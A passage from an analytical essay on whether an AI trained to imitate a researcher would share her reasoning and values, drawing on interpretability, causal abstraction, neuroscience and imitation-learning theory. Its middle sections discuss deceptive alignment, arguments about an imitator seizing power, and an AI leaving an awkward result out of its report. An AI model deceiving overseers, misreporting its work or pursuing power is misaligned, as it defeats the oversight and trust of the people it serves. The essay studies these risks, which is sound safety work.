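where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two-state source, one more zero turns (1/(n+1), n/(n+1)) into (1/(n+2), (n+1)/(n+2)), as it should.

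The main experiment used a source with three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about its hidden state, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. After training a transformer to predict the symbols, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct belief for each input. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal also appeared for the 80% of inputs that they had left out of the fit, but disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

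Another source emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It gives rise to 36 different beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction about the next symbol. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. This is probably because beliefs that lead to the same prediction about the next symbol can lead to different predictions about later ones, so a network that merged them would predict later symbols less accurately.

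Shai and colleagues also say that a model trained on the writing of many users has to infer which user it is dealing with and then that user's state. Hannah's imitator would have to do both. But the sources Shai and colleagues used had at most five states, and they did not test whether the networks use the beliefs to make predictions. They expect the full belief for natural language to be too large for the residual stream, so a model could hold only a compressed form.

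Later work partly fills these gaps. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing open language models long strings of letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly invented. The models could learn about each source only from the string itself. After about 15,000 letters, linear maps recovered the correct beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the belief inside the network with one from a different string, and the predictions shifted to match. A randomly chosen belief did not have this effect. They caution that the effect could come from the part of the belief that encodes only the next symbol, and that they selected sources on which the models do well.

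The beliefs a model forms about ordinary writing are harder to study, because nobody knows the hidden states behind the writing. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) solved this by adding a known hidden state. A language model wrote fairly ordinary text while Jerpelea nudged it, at every word or part of a word, in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally changed to a neighbour. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the hidden direction with an R² of 0.49 and identified it correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with access to the original model. A second transformer, trained on text that jumped between directions at random, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the first one's text. So most of the tracking came from recognising a direction by its words, and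 only a little from learning which directions tend to follow which.

The evidence is even weaker without a planted source. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar structures in large pretrained models, in which only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

These experiments make it reasonable to expect that an imitator would carry a running estimate of Hannah's state of mind, though nobody has looked for such an estimate of a particular person. The estimate corresponds to the observer's belief in the two-state example, so finding one would be evidence that the imitator models her values but would not show that it shares them. This distinction matters less as the estimate becomes more certain. If the observer knows the source's state with certainty, its belief is a record of that state, and updating the belief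 means applying the source's own rules.

### When the person is easy to predict

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth calls the actress argument sound but looks for conditions under which it loses its force. He attributes the extra difficulty of prediction to conditional probabilities. Suppose somebody had a program that behaved like Hannah. Running it once would produce a review she might have written. But training an imitator requires the probability of the review she did write, and the obvious way to get that from the program is to run it many times and count how often it produces that review.

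With the two-state source, this quickly becomes hopeless as the sequence gets longer. If we started the source in state A a thousand times to estimate the chance of a 1 after nine zeros, only about 20 runs would produce the nine zeros and be usable. For twenty zeros, about 2 runs in 100,000 would be usable. For a page of Hannah's prose, practically no run would match.

The difficulty disappears for a deterministic agent, one whose state and situation allow only one action. A single run then gives the prediction, so sampling and predicting take the same amount of computation. Wyeth therefore suggests that, close to perfect prediction, training may not favour an actress over a plain simulation of the person, provided developers can make the prediction problem easy enough. He proposes making it easier by giving the imitator recordings from the person's brain.

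A predictor needs to see whatever decides the next word, so determinism is not quite the right condition. Yudkowsky's list of primes came from multiplication, which is deterministic, and it is hard to predict only because the page gives the product before the factors. The two-state source is random, yet if the observer could see its state at every step, one bit would be enough for perfect predictions. The observer needed the count only because the state was hidden. Hannah's emails don't show most of her state either, so an imitator trained on them is some way from the conditions in which Wyeth's point would help.

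If those conditions held, we would have one less reason to expect an actress, but we still couldn't conclude that training produces a simulation with Hannah's values.

### Thinking in order to predict, or by way of predicting

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky that the training objective does not settle an important question, which is whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say or by making those predictions.

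Christiano separated the two by comparing two ways of asking a model how a news story will turn out. One asks for the outcome directly. The other asks the model to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome, and takes the conclusion of that reasoning as the answer. If the second way gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons that they lead people there. Christiano thought that each way had its strengths, since a model also picks up knowledge about news stories that no person has.

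Suppose the imitator gets a new paper to review. It might predict "unconvincing" from a small sample size and the name of a research group that Hannah has criticised before. Or it might go through the questions she would ask, such as what else could have produced the result and whether the control rules that out. On papers like the ones in her records, both routes could lead to the same review. If the paper has a new kind of flaw and comes from people she admires, only an imitator that goes through her questions has much chance of finding it. The laboratory could investigate which route the imitator takes by swapping the authors' names and seeing whether the verdict changes.

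Christiano accepts that a model close to perfect prediction would have to do its cleverest thinking in order to predict. He expects AI to transform the world well before any model gets there, so he treats the question as empirical. In an earlier exchange, he had judged that existing language models mostly worked by imitation, because it was easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by devising a text that nobody could predict without the solution.

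He also thinks that the difficulty of a task reveals little about a system that is nowhere near mastering it. If rock-paper-scissors players could see each other's moves in advance, but only in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the code, but winning a third of the games would take no special skill. Another reply to Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. For a predictor with limited computing power, the most efficient way to foresee a person's systematic errors is often to go through the reasoning that produces them.

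This evidence was easier to interpret a few years ago. Developers now also train language models to solve mathematical problems correctly and to give responses that another model rates highly. Step-by-step reasoning that was rewarded for being correct needn't resemble anything a person would think. If Hannah's laboratory starts from such a model, her imitator's good reasoning may have little to do with how Hannah thinks.

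Christiano's reply supports inherited judgment better than inherited values. A sound method for checking a control experiment works no matter who uses it, so an imitator that has copied Hannah's checks benefits from them. Caring about the result isn't such a method. The imitator might write "we have to tell them" because Hannah would write that. In that case, its behavior is good enough while it predicts her accurately, but if the prediction goes wrong, it has no concern of its own to guide it.

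### Whether a predictor would have aims of its own

If an imitator does think hard to predict, some part of it may be pursuing accurate prediction as a goal, and several writers have feared that such a part could become dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*), where they answer six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans might wipe out humanity.

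They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few of those who might would then let everybody die, so an imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, which they consider a safe target, so they think anybody who predicts a catastrophe needs to explain each step with care. One weakness is that nobody has ever had the opportunity to take total control, so human records can't show what people would do with that much power, and an imitator would have to extrapolate. The claim that few people would accept extinction is more secure, but an imitator could still do a great deal of lesser harm even if it is true.

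The argument about a goal-directed subroutine comes from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. A very good predictor must decide what to think about, and it does so with the goal of predicting accurately. Control over the world's resources helps with most goals, so the part that directs the predictor's attention would try to gain it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that an agent acts on its beliefs about what its actions do. Suppose Hannah's imitator has a part that decides which passages of a paper to examine before predicting her verdict. Its choices have only ever affected the calculation under way, until the prediction comes out. A narrow model, in which its choices do nothing else, explains everything it has observed. A wider model, in which its choices also affect the outside world, needs an extra component to describe how, and that component isn't needed to explain any observation so far. Since the narrow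 model is simpler and works equally well, that part of the imitator would have no reason to think it could take over anything.

They then consider the objection that the imitator must know a lot about Earth to predict people, and Earth contains the computer it runs on, so it might acquire the wider model without extra work. They answer that an agent chooses by comparing possible actions, most of which it will never take, while a description of Earth as it is includes only the actions that do occur. Connecting all the possible actions to that description takes additional work, which the prediction task doesn't reward. They add that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that seizing power makes most sense for long-term goals.

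Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2023, that anything able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter don't dispute that the ability would be there. But a planning routine must be given the goal, the available actions and their effects, and it only returns a plan. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails has no effect until something sends the emails. They also note that an imitator has to simulate human planning, which is decent but a bit lazy, and far from the relentless optimisation that would make a takeover attractive.

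These replies seem convincing for a system that only predicts Hannah's words from her records. They are less convincing for the system her laboratory wants, which would send emails, start experiments and read the results. The laboratory would itself be connecting the plans to the world. If the imitator also kept training on that experience, the narrow model would no longer account for everything the imitator had observed.

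The best-known remaining worry is deceptive alignment, from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Applied to imitators, the worry is that a part of the system with its own aims might imitate well throughout training to avoid being changed, and then pursue those aims once people rely on the system. Cohen and Hutter object that the only useful thing such a part could do during training is approve the work of whatever does the imitating, which requires no intelligence. Since training keeps adjusting the parameters towards better predictions, it would tend to put that part's parameters to some other use. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

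They also discuss a scenario from the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator mistakes its own recent output for the start of a story about a rogue AI and continues the story. They doubt this would happen unless somebody arranged it. Even then, they argue, human authors can't write plans for world conquest that would work, so an imitation of a human author couldn't either. This is a fair answer about extinction, but Hannah's laboratory also has to worry about smaller harms that a novelist could easily write into a story, such as an AI leaving one result out of its report. Her copy's instructions would truthfully describe it as an AI working unsupervised. Her records contain nobody in that position, whereas the fiction that the underlying model learned from contains many such characters.

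Cohen and Hutter's argument would apply to an imitator of almost anyone, because it relies on the limits of human power and the rarity of people who want everybody dead. It does not depend on the merits for which the laboratory chose Hannah. It also assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate well, which the laboratory is unsure about. An imitator could satisfy every claim Cohen and Hutter make and still be worse than Hannah at admitting to an awkward result.

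Their case applies to pure imitation, too, but a laboratory under pressure for results might also reward the imitator for useful findings and rely on a penalty to keep it close to what Hannah would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, find that such a penalty does not reliably control a capable agent when the penalty measures distance from a prediction of the trusted person. Suppose Hannah would never delete a colleague's data. A predictor that has never seen her in the situation can't rule out the deletion, and might give it a probability of 1% (an invented figure). In the standard version of the penalty, an agent that is sure to delete the data incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, which a large enough reward would outweigh. If the penalty used Hannah's true probability of zero, it would be infinite and no reward could outweigh it.

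## Whether matching outputs implies matching insides

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. He wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which the second speaker always answers sensibly. To make the answers convincing, they imagine a definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. After the visitor replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and repeats this process until the hour is up.

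He also lets the programmers work out Aunt Bertha's answers from a complete psychological or physiological theory of her. If they did the same for Hannah, the machine would say what she would say to anything a visitor could type in the hour. The predictor of the two-state source kept a running estimate of the source's state, but Block's machine keeps only its place in a list, and nothing in it weighs evidence or cares whether an awkward result comes out. Behaviour therefore doesn't tell us what mechanism produced it, even if we include behaviour that could have been elicited but wasn't. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's conclusion about intelligence and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what shows it has none. But however we use the word "intelligence", the laboratory still has the problem that two systems could give the same answers for an hour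 and have nothing in common inside.

Block claims only that such a lookup table is logically possible. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable parameters could memorise answers to common questions, but to answer the rest well it has to use the same machinery for many different questions. An imitator that did well on unfamiliar papers therefore could not be a lookup table.

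It could still be something other than Hannah's way of thinking. Block himself suggests a smaller hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which picked out key words such as "father" and turned the user's sentences back into questions. He thinks it might do as well as most people in a long test, because people get bored, misread things and ramble.

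His chess example is closer to the laboratory's worry. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves on the other's board. A record of either game would suggest a strong player for as long as both grandmasters kept playing, but if one of them stopped, Jones would have no idea what to do.

A different mechanism isn't necessarily worse. Block imagines Martians who behave as sensibly as people but process information quite differently, and he thinks calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. Hannah's colleagues might come to trust a Martian, but only by watching it work, because none of their trust in Hannah would carry over.

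Block has doubts about emulations too. He suspects that a computer simulating a person by calculating the changes in all of the person's neurons would not be thinking, although he admits that he hasn't argued the case fully. In a footnote he says that the difference in cases like these, for him, is whether the causal relations among the machine's states mirror those among our mental states. Hannah's laboratory can leave open whether her emulation thinks, but it needs some way to check whether the causal relations match.

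### A test for the same mechanism

Causal abstraction, a theory that philosophers and computer scientists developed for comparing systems described in different terms, can be used to test whether two systems match inside. Researchers propose a map between the parts of the two systems. They then change a part in one system and its counterpart in the other, and check whether the effects correspond.

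Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use small circuits to explain it. Suppose two experiments each produce a yes-or-no result, and somebody runs each of them twice. Write the four results as A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄, each either 0 or 1. A first circuit works in two stages:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ agree, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ agree, and 0 otherwise.
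- The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

A second circuit has D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which works out the final answer from all four results in one step. Its output just copies D₂. The circuits give the same output for all sixteen possible inputs, so no test of outputs can tell them apart, but interfering with the circuits does.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
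|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0, 0, 0, 1 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, output 0 | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0, output 0 |
| Same inputs, but first internal value changed to 0 | B₂ stays at 0, output becomes 1 | D₂ stays at 0, output stays at 0 |

The first circuit uses B₁ to reach its answer. The second calculates D₁ and then ignores it.

Researchers usually take the new value from a run on another input. If A₁ and A₂ had been 0 and 1, the first internal value would have been 0, so the researcher copies that 0 into the run with inputs 0, 0, 0, 1. This is called an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for methods of examining the insides of language models, scores a proposed match by the proportion of these swaps in which both systems give the same output.

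Geiger and colleagues put the general condition in one line. Let L be the detailed system, H the simpler description of it, and i an interference with L. Let τ be the map from the states of L to the states of H, and ω the map from interferences with L to interferences with H. Then H describes how L works if, for every i that the maps cover,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Making a change to the detailed system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and applying it to the simple description.

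The laboratory could use this method on an imitator. Suppose researchers suspect that the imitator, like Hannah, first decides whether a control experiment rules out other explanations, then bases its verdict on that decision. They would find the activity that seems to encode the decision, record it while the imitator reads a paper with a sound control, and insert it while the imitator reads a paper with a weak one. If they are right, the verdict should become more favorable, but the complaints about the statistics should remain.

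### How much freedom the map has

The second circuit fails the test only if D₁ has to correspond to B₁ and D₂ to B₂. Geiger and colleagues show that it can pass if we may divide up its states differently. We define a new quantity that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they aren't, and let it correspond to B₂. In the example, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so the new quantity is 0, as B₂ was. If we change D₁ to 0 and hold the new quantity at 0, D₂ must become 1, and the output then becomes 1, exactly as in the first circuit. The circuits match perfectly, but only because following this mapping meant changing D₂, which stores the finished answer.

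This is a problem for Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation, which allows any one-to-one relabelling of states. By that definition, each of these circuits emulates the other. A definition meant to capture shared mechanism has to limit which relabellings it allows.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm for the task that the network solves. One assumption is that the network keeps all the information about its input, so the map can recover that input from the network's internal state. Another is that some internal state produces each possible output. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer itself and put the network into a state that gives that answer, so the match comes from the map's computation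 rather than the network's.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. One task was a larger version of the equality puzzle above. Sutter and colleagues used their most complex maps to match a network with random, untrained connections to the two-stage algorithm in over 80% of swaps, compared with about half by guessing. Another task used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and must supply "Juana". The two smallest models never learned to do this, but flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match reached 100% for untrained models.

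Sutter and colleagues describe two restrictions on the map. The first is to keep it simple, usually linear, so that it can rotate and combine the network's internal numbers but can't compute much with them. In the largest language model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and the quality of the match roughly followed the model's progress at the task. The second restriction is to test the map on a new kind of material. The flexible maps did well on new sentences containing familiar names, but failed on names that had not appeared while the researchers were fitting the map. Neither restriction has a firm theoretical basis. Networks may well store some things in ways that no linear map can find, and Sutter and colleagues say researchers have to judge case by case.

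A linear map can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model whose internal state registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and separately has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The two are unrelated in normal use, but a linear map can connect them so that swapping "man" for "woman" inside the model turns "is" into "are". This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural. Fitting such maps to real language models produced similar illusions in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. *Parasite Features* concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for having found a real mechanism.

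In Hannah's case, such a map could link a signal that a control is weak to whatever determines the verdict, even if the imitator never uses that signal. An imitator that judges papers by their authors' names would then look like a careful reviewer. The laboratory would still need to edit the papers themselves, as in the test of swapping the names.

An emulation has an advantage here that I haven't seen anyone spell out. Its map exists before the test, since each simulated neuron stands for one particular neuron in Hannah's head, so researchers don't have to search for a map that makes the match work and risk finding a spurious one. But they can't interfere with Hannah's brain as freely as with an artificial network, where only their computers limit them. They would have only the results of whatever stimulation experiments she had agreed to in life, and they could never run another after the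 scan.

### Different insides with the same output

The best-known biological example is a small cluster of neurons in the stomachs of crabs. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a group of pacemaker neurons and two other kinds of neuron fire in turn, about once a second. Prinz, Bucher and Marder found in 2004 that models of this circuit could produce much the same rhythm with many different settings for the neurons and synapses, a property biologists call degeneracy.

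*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a later set of simplified computer circuits. The neurons start and stop firing in the same order in every circuit, with timing that resembles that of real crabs, but seven of the fifteen adjustable parameters range over more than 94% of the values the modellers allowed. Knowing the rhythm would therefore reveal almost nothing about any one of those seven by itself, although combinations of them may be more tightly constrained.

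An invented example shows why this matters under stress. Suppose the speed of a rhythm is the product of two quantities. In cool water, these are 2 and 3 in one animal and 6 and 1 in another, so both animals have a speed of 6, and measuring their speeds there any number of times would not distinguish the animals. If warming adds 1 to the first quantity, the first animal's speed becomes 3 × 3 = 9 and the second's becomes 7 × 1 = 7.

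Eve Marder's laboratory has tested crab circuits under this kind of stress. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* covers warming, both in the intact circuit and in isolated pacemaker neurons. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* covers extreme acidity and alkalinity in the stomach circuit and in the nine-neuron circuit that drives the heart. The general finding is that circuits that look alike in ordinary conditions diverge when the stress is severe enough.

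But some relationships hold up well in heat. The crab's stomach has a second, slower rhythm with a period of six to ten seconds. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* reports that the coupling between the two rhythms is maintained as temperature changes. Crabs can't keep their bodies warm, so their circuits have always had to work across a range of temperatures. Degenerate circuits can produce matching outputs over a wide range of conditions if something has forced them to. An imitator's training forces its outputs to match Hannah's only in situations like those in her records.

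Degeneracy also counts against a careless emulation. If the builders can't measure how strongly each of Hannah's neurons responds, they may adjust the unknown values until the model reproduces her recorded brain activity. The crab circuits suggest that many sets of values would do this. One of those sets might be hers, but the builders could easily pick another and get a copy that matches her recordings but behaves differently in other situations. Measuring the wiring alone may not rule out enough of these sets, because a wiring map doesn't record the neurons' own electrical currents. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in a model of the pyloric circuit with three cells and seven synapses, the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to those currents.

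Artificial networks can differ in the same way. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw the same picture, some found by an open-ended evolutionary search and others produced by ordinary training towards that picture. The task is so small that researchers can display each internal unit's contribution as its own picture. The outputs were the same, but the insides looked very different. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to leave a network "fractured", with what should be one piece of knowledge split into several disconnected pieces, and "entangled", with behaviours that should be independent interfering with one another.

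For an imitator, a fracture might mean that Hannah's one habit of asking what else could explain a result becomes a dozen separate habits, one for medical papers, one for papers on language models and so on. Each might work in its own field, but none would apply to a paper in a new field, where Hannah would ask her usual question. It is still a hypothesis that large language models are fractured in this way, and the direct comparison involves networks far simpler than any imitator of a person would be.

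### Evidence that insides converge

Other evidence suggests that training a model to copy what people do can bring its insides closer to theirs. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*, Binz and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, an existing language model that they trained further on people's choices in psychological experiments. The team put 160 experiments into ordinary language, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. The experiments involve gambling, learning from rewards and, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, moral dilemmas.

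Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did. Binz and colleagues then compared its internal activity with recordings of human brain activity and found that the two corresponded more closely after the extra training than before. That training used only people's choices and did not reward the model for resembling a brain, so the result is evidence that training a model to match human outputs can also make its internal activity more like a human's.

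How far it pulls them is uncertain. Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers point out that Centaur can do things people can't, such as repeat back strings of digits far too long for human short-term memory. A model that used people's mechanism for remembering digits ought to share its limits. Centaur is also a model of people in general. Its data average roughly 170 choices per participant, mostly in tasks where the options were set in advance, whereas Hannah is valuable to the laboratory because she thinks of options that nobody has listed.

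Researchers had been comparing language models with brains for years before Centaur. Typically, volunteers read or listen to a text in a scanner, and a language model processes the same text. The researchers fit a linear map from the model's internal numbers to the activity at each place in the brain, then test the map's predictions on text they held back. They compare the score with a "noise ceiling", the best score any model could get given the noise in the recordings.

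People on LessWrong disagree about how to interpret the results. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) agrees with Yudkowsky that predicting a process well doesn't imply working like it. A programmer can predict what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine code and running the instructions one at a time, as a computer does. The post argues that making similar mistakes doesn't imply working alike either. Language models of the time often made the mistakes an inattentive person would make, which the post explains by saying that they were about as good at the task as an inattentive person, since there are many ways to get something wrong.

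One commenter answered with a list of more than a dozen brain studies and mentioned unpublished work in which the largest models reached about 90% of the noise ceiling in some regions. The post's author replied that the studies supported a resemblance to the parts of the brain that process language, but he had meant the brain as a whole. This seems a fair reply, and it matters for Hannah because every competent speaker of English has language areas that work in broadly the same way, including people whom the laboratory would never trust with the job.

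It also isn't clear what produces the high scores. According to its title, one paper on the list finds that word meanings contribute more to the similarity than sentence structure does. Another raises the possibility that language models fit brain data because models and brains have both discovered generally useful features of language, not because brains work by predicting the next word. These comparisons also mostly show that a model and a brain carry related information, and they don't involve interfering with either one. In the example of the two small circuits, D₁ matches B₁ perfectly, so that pair would get the highest possible score on a scan comparison.

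Another commenter suggested a better experiment: play a person a stream of data with a hidden pattern as sound, feed the same stream to an untrained network as symbols, and see whether both mispredict the same parts of the continuation. The network would have had no human examples to copy, so shared errors would be harder to attribute to imitation. The post's author said that no comparison of errors would convince him unless somebody also looked at the mechanisms. I think that is too strict, because an experiment like this could shift our confidence a good deal without settling the question.

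### How much a match should raise confidence

By Bayes' rule, a match between the copy and Hannah changes the odds that they share a mechanism as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(match | shared) / P(match | not shared)

The ratio on the right determines how strongly a match counts as evidence. A match is strong evidence if a copy with a different mechanism would probably have failed to produce it. All the numbers in the table are invented. It starts from a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the imitator shares Hannah's way of judging control experiments, and treats each result separately.

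| What the laboratory finds | P(match), shared | P(match), not shared | Chance of shared mechanism afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It agrees with her on questions like those in its training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% |
| Internal swaps work, using a flexible map fitted to make them work | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| It repeats her unusual mistakes on new kinds of paper | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Internal swaps work on new kinds of paper, using a simple map fixed in advance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% |

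The result in the first row barely changes the chance because the imitator's makers trained it to agree with Hannah, so we would expect agreement whether or not the training produced anything like her reasoning. The flexible map doesn't change the chance at all, which is what Sutter and colleagues' result on untrained networks means in practice. If the last two results were independent, finding both would raise the chance to about 73%. That is a substantial improvement, but it concerns only one of Hannah's habits, and the laboratory would have to repeat the work for her willingness to report an awkward result.

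The same agreement can be much stronger evidence of shared mechanism when it comes from an emulation. Suppose the builders set every value in the model from measurements of Hannah's brain tissue and never looked at her answers. A model with serious mistakes would most likely produce gibberish. If it had a one in a thousand chance of matching her on a hundred questions, against 0.95 for an accurate model, then a match would raise even a 10% chance of shared mechanism to 99%. But if the builders had tuned the unknown values until the model's answers matched hers, and a wrong model then had a 50% chance of passing, the same match would raise the 10% to only 17%. The laboratory would do well to set aside much of Hannah's reviews and recordings before anybody starts to build either copy, so that both can be tested on material they weren't fitted to.

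## New situations, long tasks and continued learning

The laboratory could hold back some of Hannah's reviews and compare a copy's answers with hers one at a time. But the copy's job would be a project of many steps, in which each decision affects the situations it faces next. A copy that agrees with Hannah on 99 questions out of 100 could still take such a project in a direction she would never have chosen.

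### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get for an imitator that learns in the simplest way, by predicting what a person did at each step of recorded work. The records contain only situations the person got into. Once the imitator works alone, its own choices determine what it sees next. Suppose Hannah would follow up an odd result and her imitator dismisses it. The imitator's next step then starts from a draft that treats the result as noise. Hannah never wrote a draft like that, so her records don't show how she would continue from one.

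Their bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let T be the number of steps in the project. Let e be the imitator's average error rate on Hannah's own path, meaning the chance that it chooses differently from her in a situation she would have reached herself. Assume that she always makes the same choice in the same situation, and count each step as a success or a failure. Until its first error, the imitator is exactly where Hannah would be. The chance that it errs anywhere along her path is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is eT. In the worst case it is lost from then on, but it can't lose more than T steps. So

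expected steps lost ≤ eT × T = eT²

The table uses an error rate of 0.01.

| Steps in the project (T) | Steps lost if each error costs one step | Steps lost if everything fails after the first error | The bound, eT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 (so no limit at all) |

The third column comes from a sum in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), on the assumption that the error rate e is the same at every step. The first error falls on step t with chance e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹, and the imitator then loses that step and all later ones.

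For a project of 100 steps, the bound allows failure at every step. This can happen because e is an average. An imitator that always went wrong at the first step, but would have made no other mistake on Hannah's path, would also have an error rate of 1 in 100, and it would fail at every step.

The worst case is much better if errors are recoverable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) uses u for the most that a single error can add to the total cost if the person takes over straight afterwards. The expected loss is then at most u × e × T, which is one step in the 100-step project if u is 1. Hannah could often recover from a bad draft by rereading the data and putting the odd result back. But e is now the error rate in the situations that the imitator gets itself into, and a low error rate in the situations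 Hannah gets into herself doesn't guarantee a low one there.

Ross and colleagues therefore proposed training the imitator on its own mistakes. The imitator works for a while, the person says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add her answers to the data and retrain it. This method, called DAgger, did better than earlier ones at a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. Hannah could train her imitator this way while she is alive. But the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the length of the project, so a project that takes months would require a lot of work from a senior researcher.

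An emulation would also make mistakes and end up in situations Hannah would never have reached. But a faithful emulation would react to a bad draft by the same rules as to any other draft, so it should recover about as well as she would. The worst case, which assumes that the copy has no idea what to do in such situations, should therefore not apply to it. An emulation with the wrong settings has a different problem, because its faulty neurons would affect every step, even in situations Hannah would have reached herself.

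### When long tasks are less dangerous

Later results suggest that the square of T is often too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the number of complete records available for training, n, and ask how much the imitator loses. They assume that it uses one rule throughout the project and learns by minimising the same kind of logarithmic loss that language models use. If M is the number of rules it could have learned, the expected loss for a person who always acts the same way in the same situation grows roughly as

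T × log M / n

whereas the standard analysis gave T² × log M / n. With invented values of 100 steps, 200 recorded projects and log M = 20, and leaving out constant factors, the new formula gives 10 lost steps. The old one gives 1,000, which is ten times the length of the project.

The improvement comes from treating each record as a whole. A longer project contains more examples of the same rule, so the error rate per step can fall as projects get longer. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks did not make the imitators worse relative to the programs they copied. Their simpler experiments with language generation gave mostly similar but less clear results.

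But Hannah may not meet the conditions. The rules available to the imitator have to include hers, and whether they do is much of what the laboratory wants to find out. Her choices would also look partly random to anything that can't see what she is thinking. Foster and colleagues prove that for people who choose partly at random, the loss can't in general be kept from growing with T², although it again grows only with T under a condition similar to recoverability. Third, she has to follow the same rule from the first step to the last, and she might not if the project teaches her something.

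They also prove that, without further assumptions, consulting the person during training can't improve on learning from her records. Hannah's marking sessions may still help. Foster and colleagues think the benefits other researchers have seen from such consultation are probably real, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

### Copying the wrong cause

An imitator can also agree with Hannah for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes imitators that rely on something that merely accompanied the person's choice. They may have all the information the person had, but the records don't show which parts of it made her choose as she did. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee. If the cup is next to a bowl in every demonstration, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It will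 then pick up the cup when the bowl is beside it, but fail if the bowl is moved.

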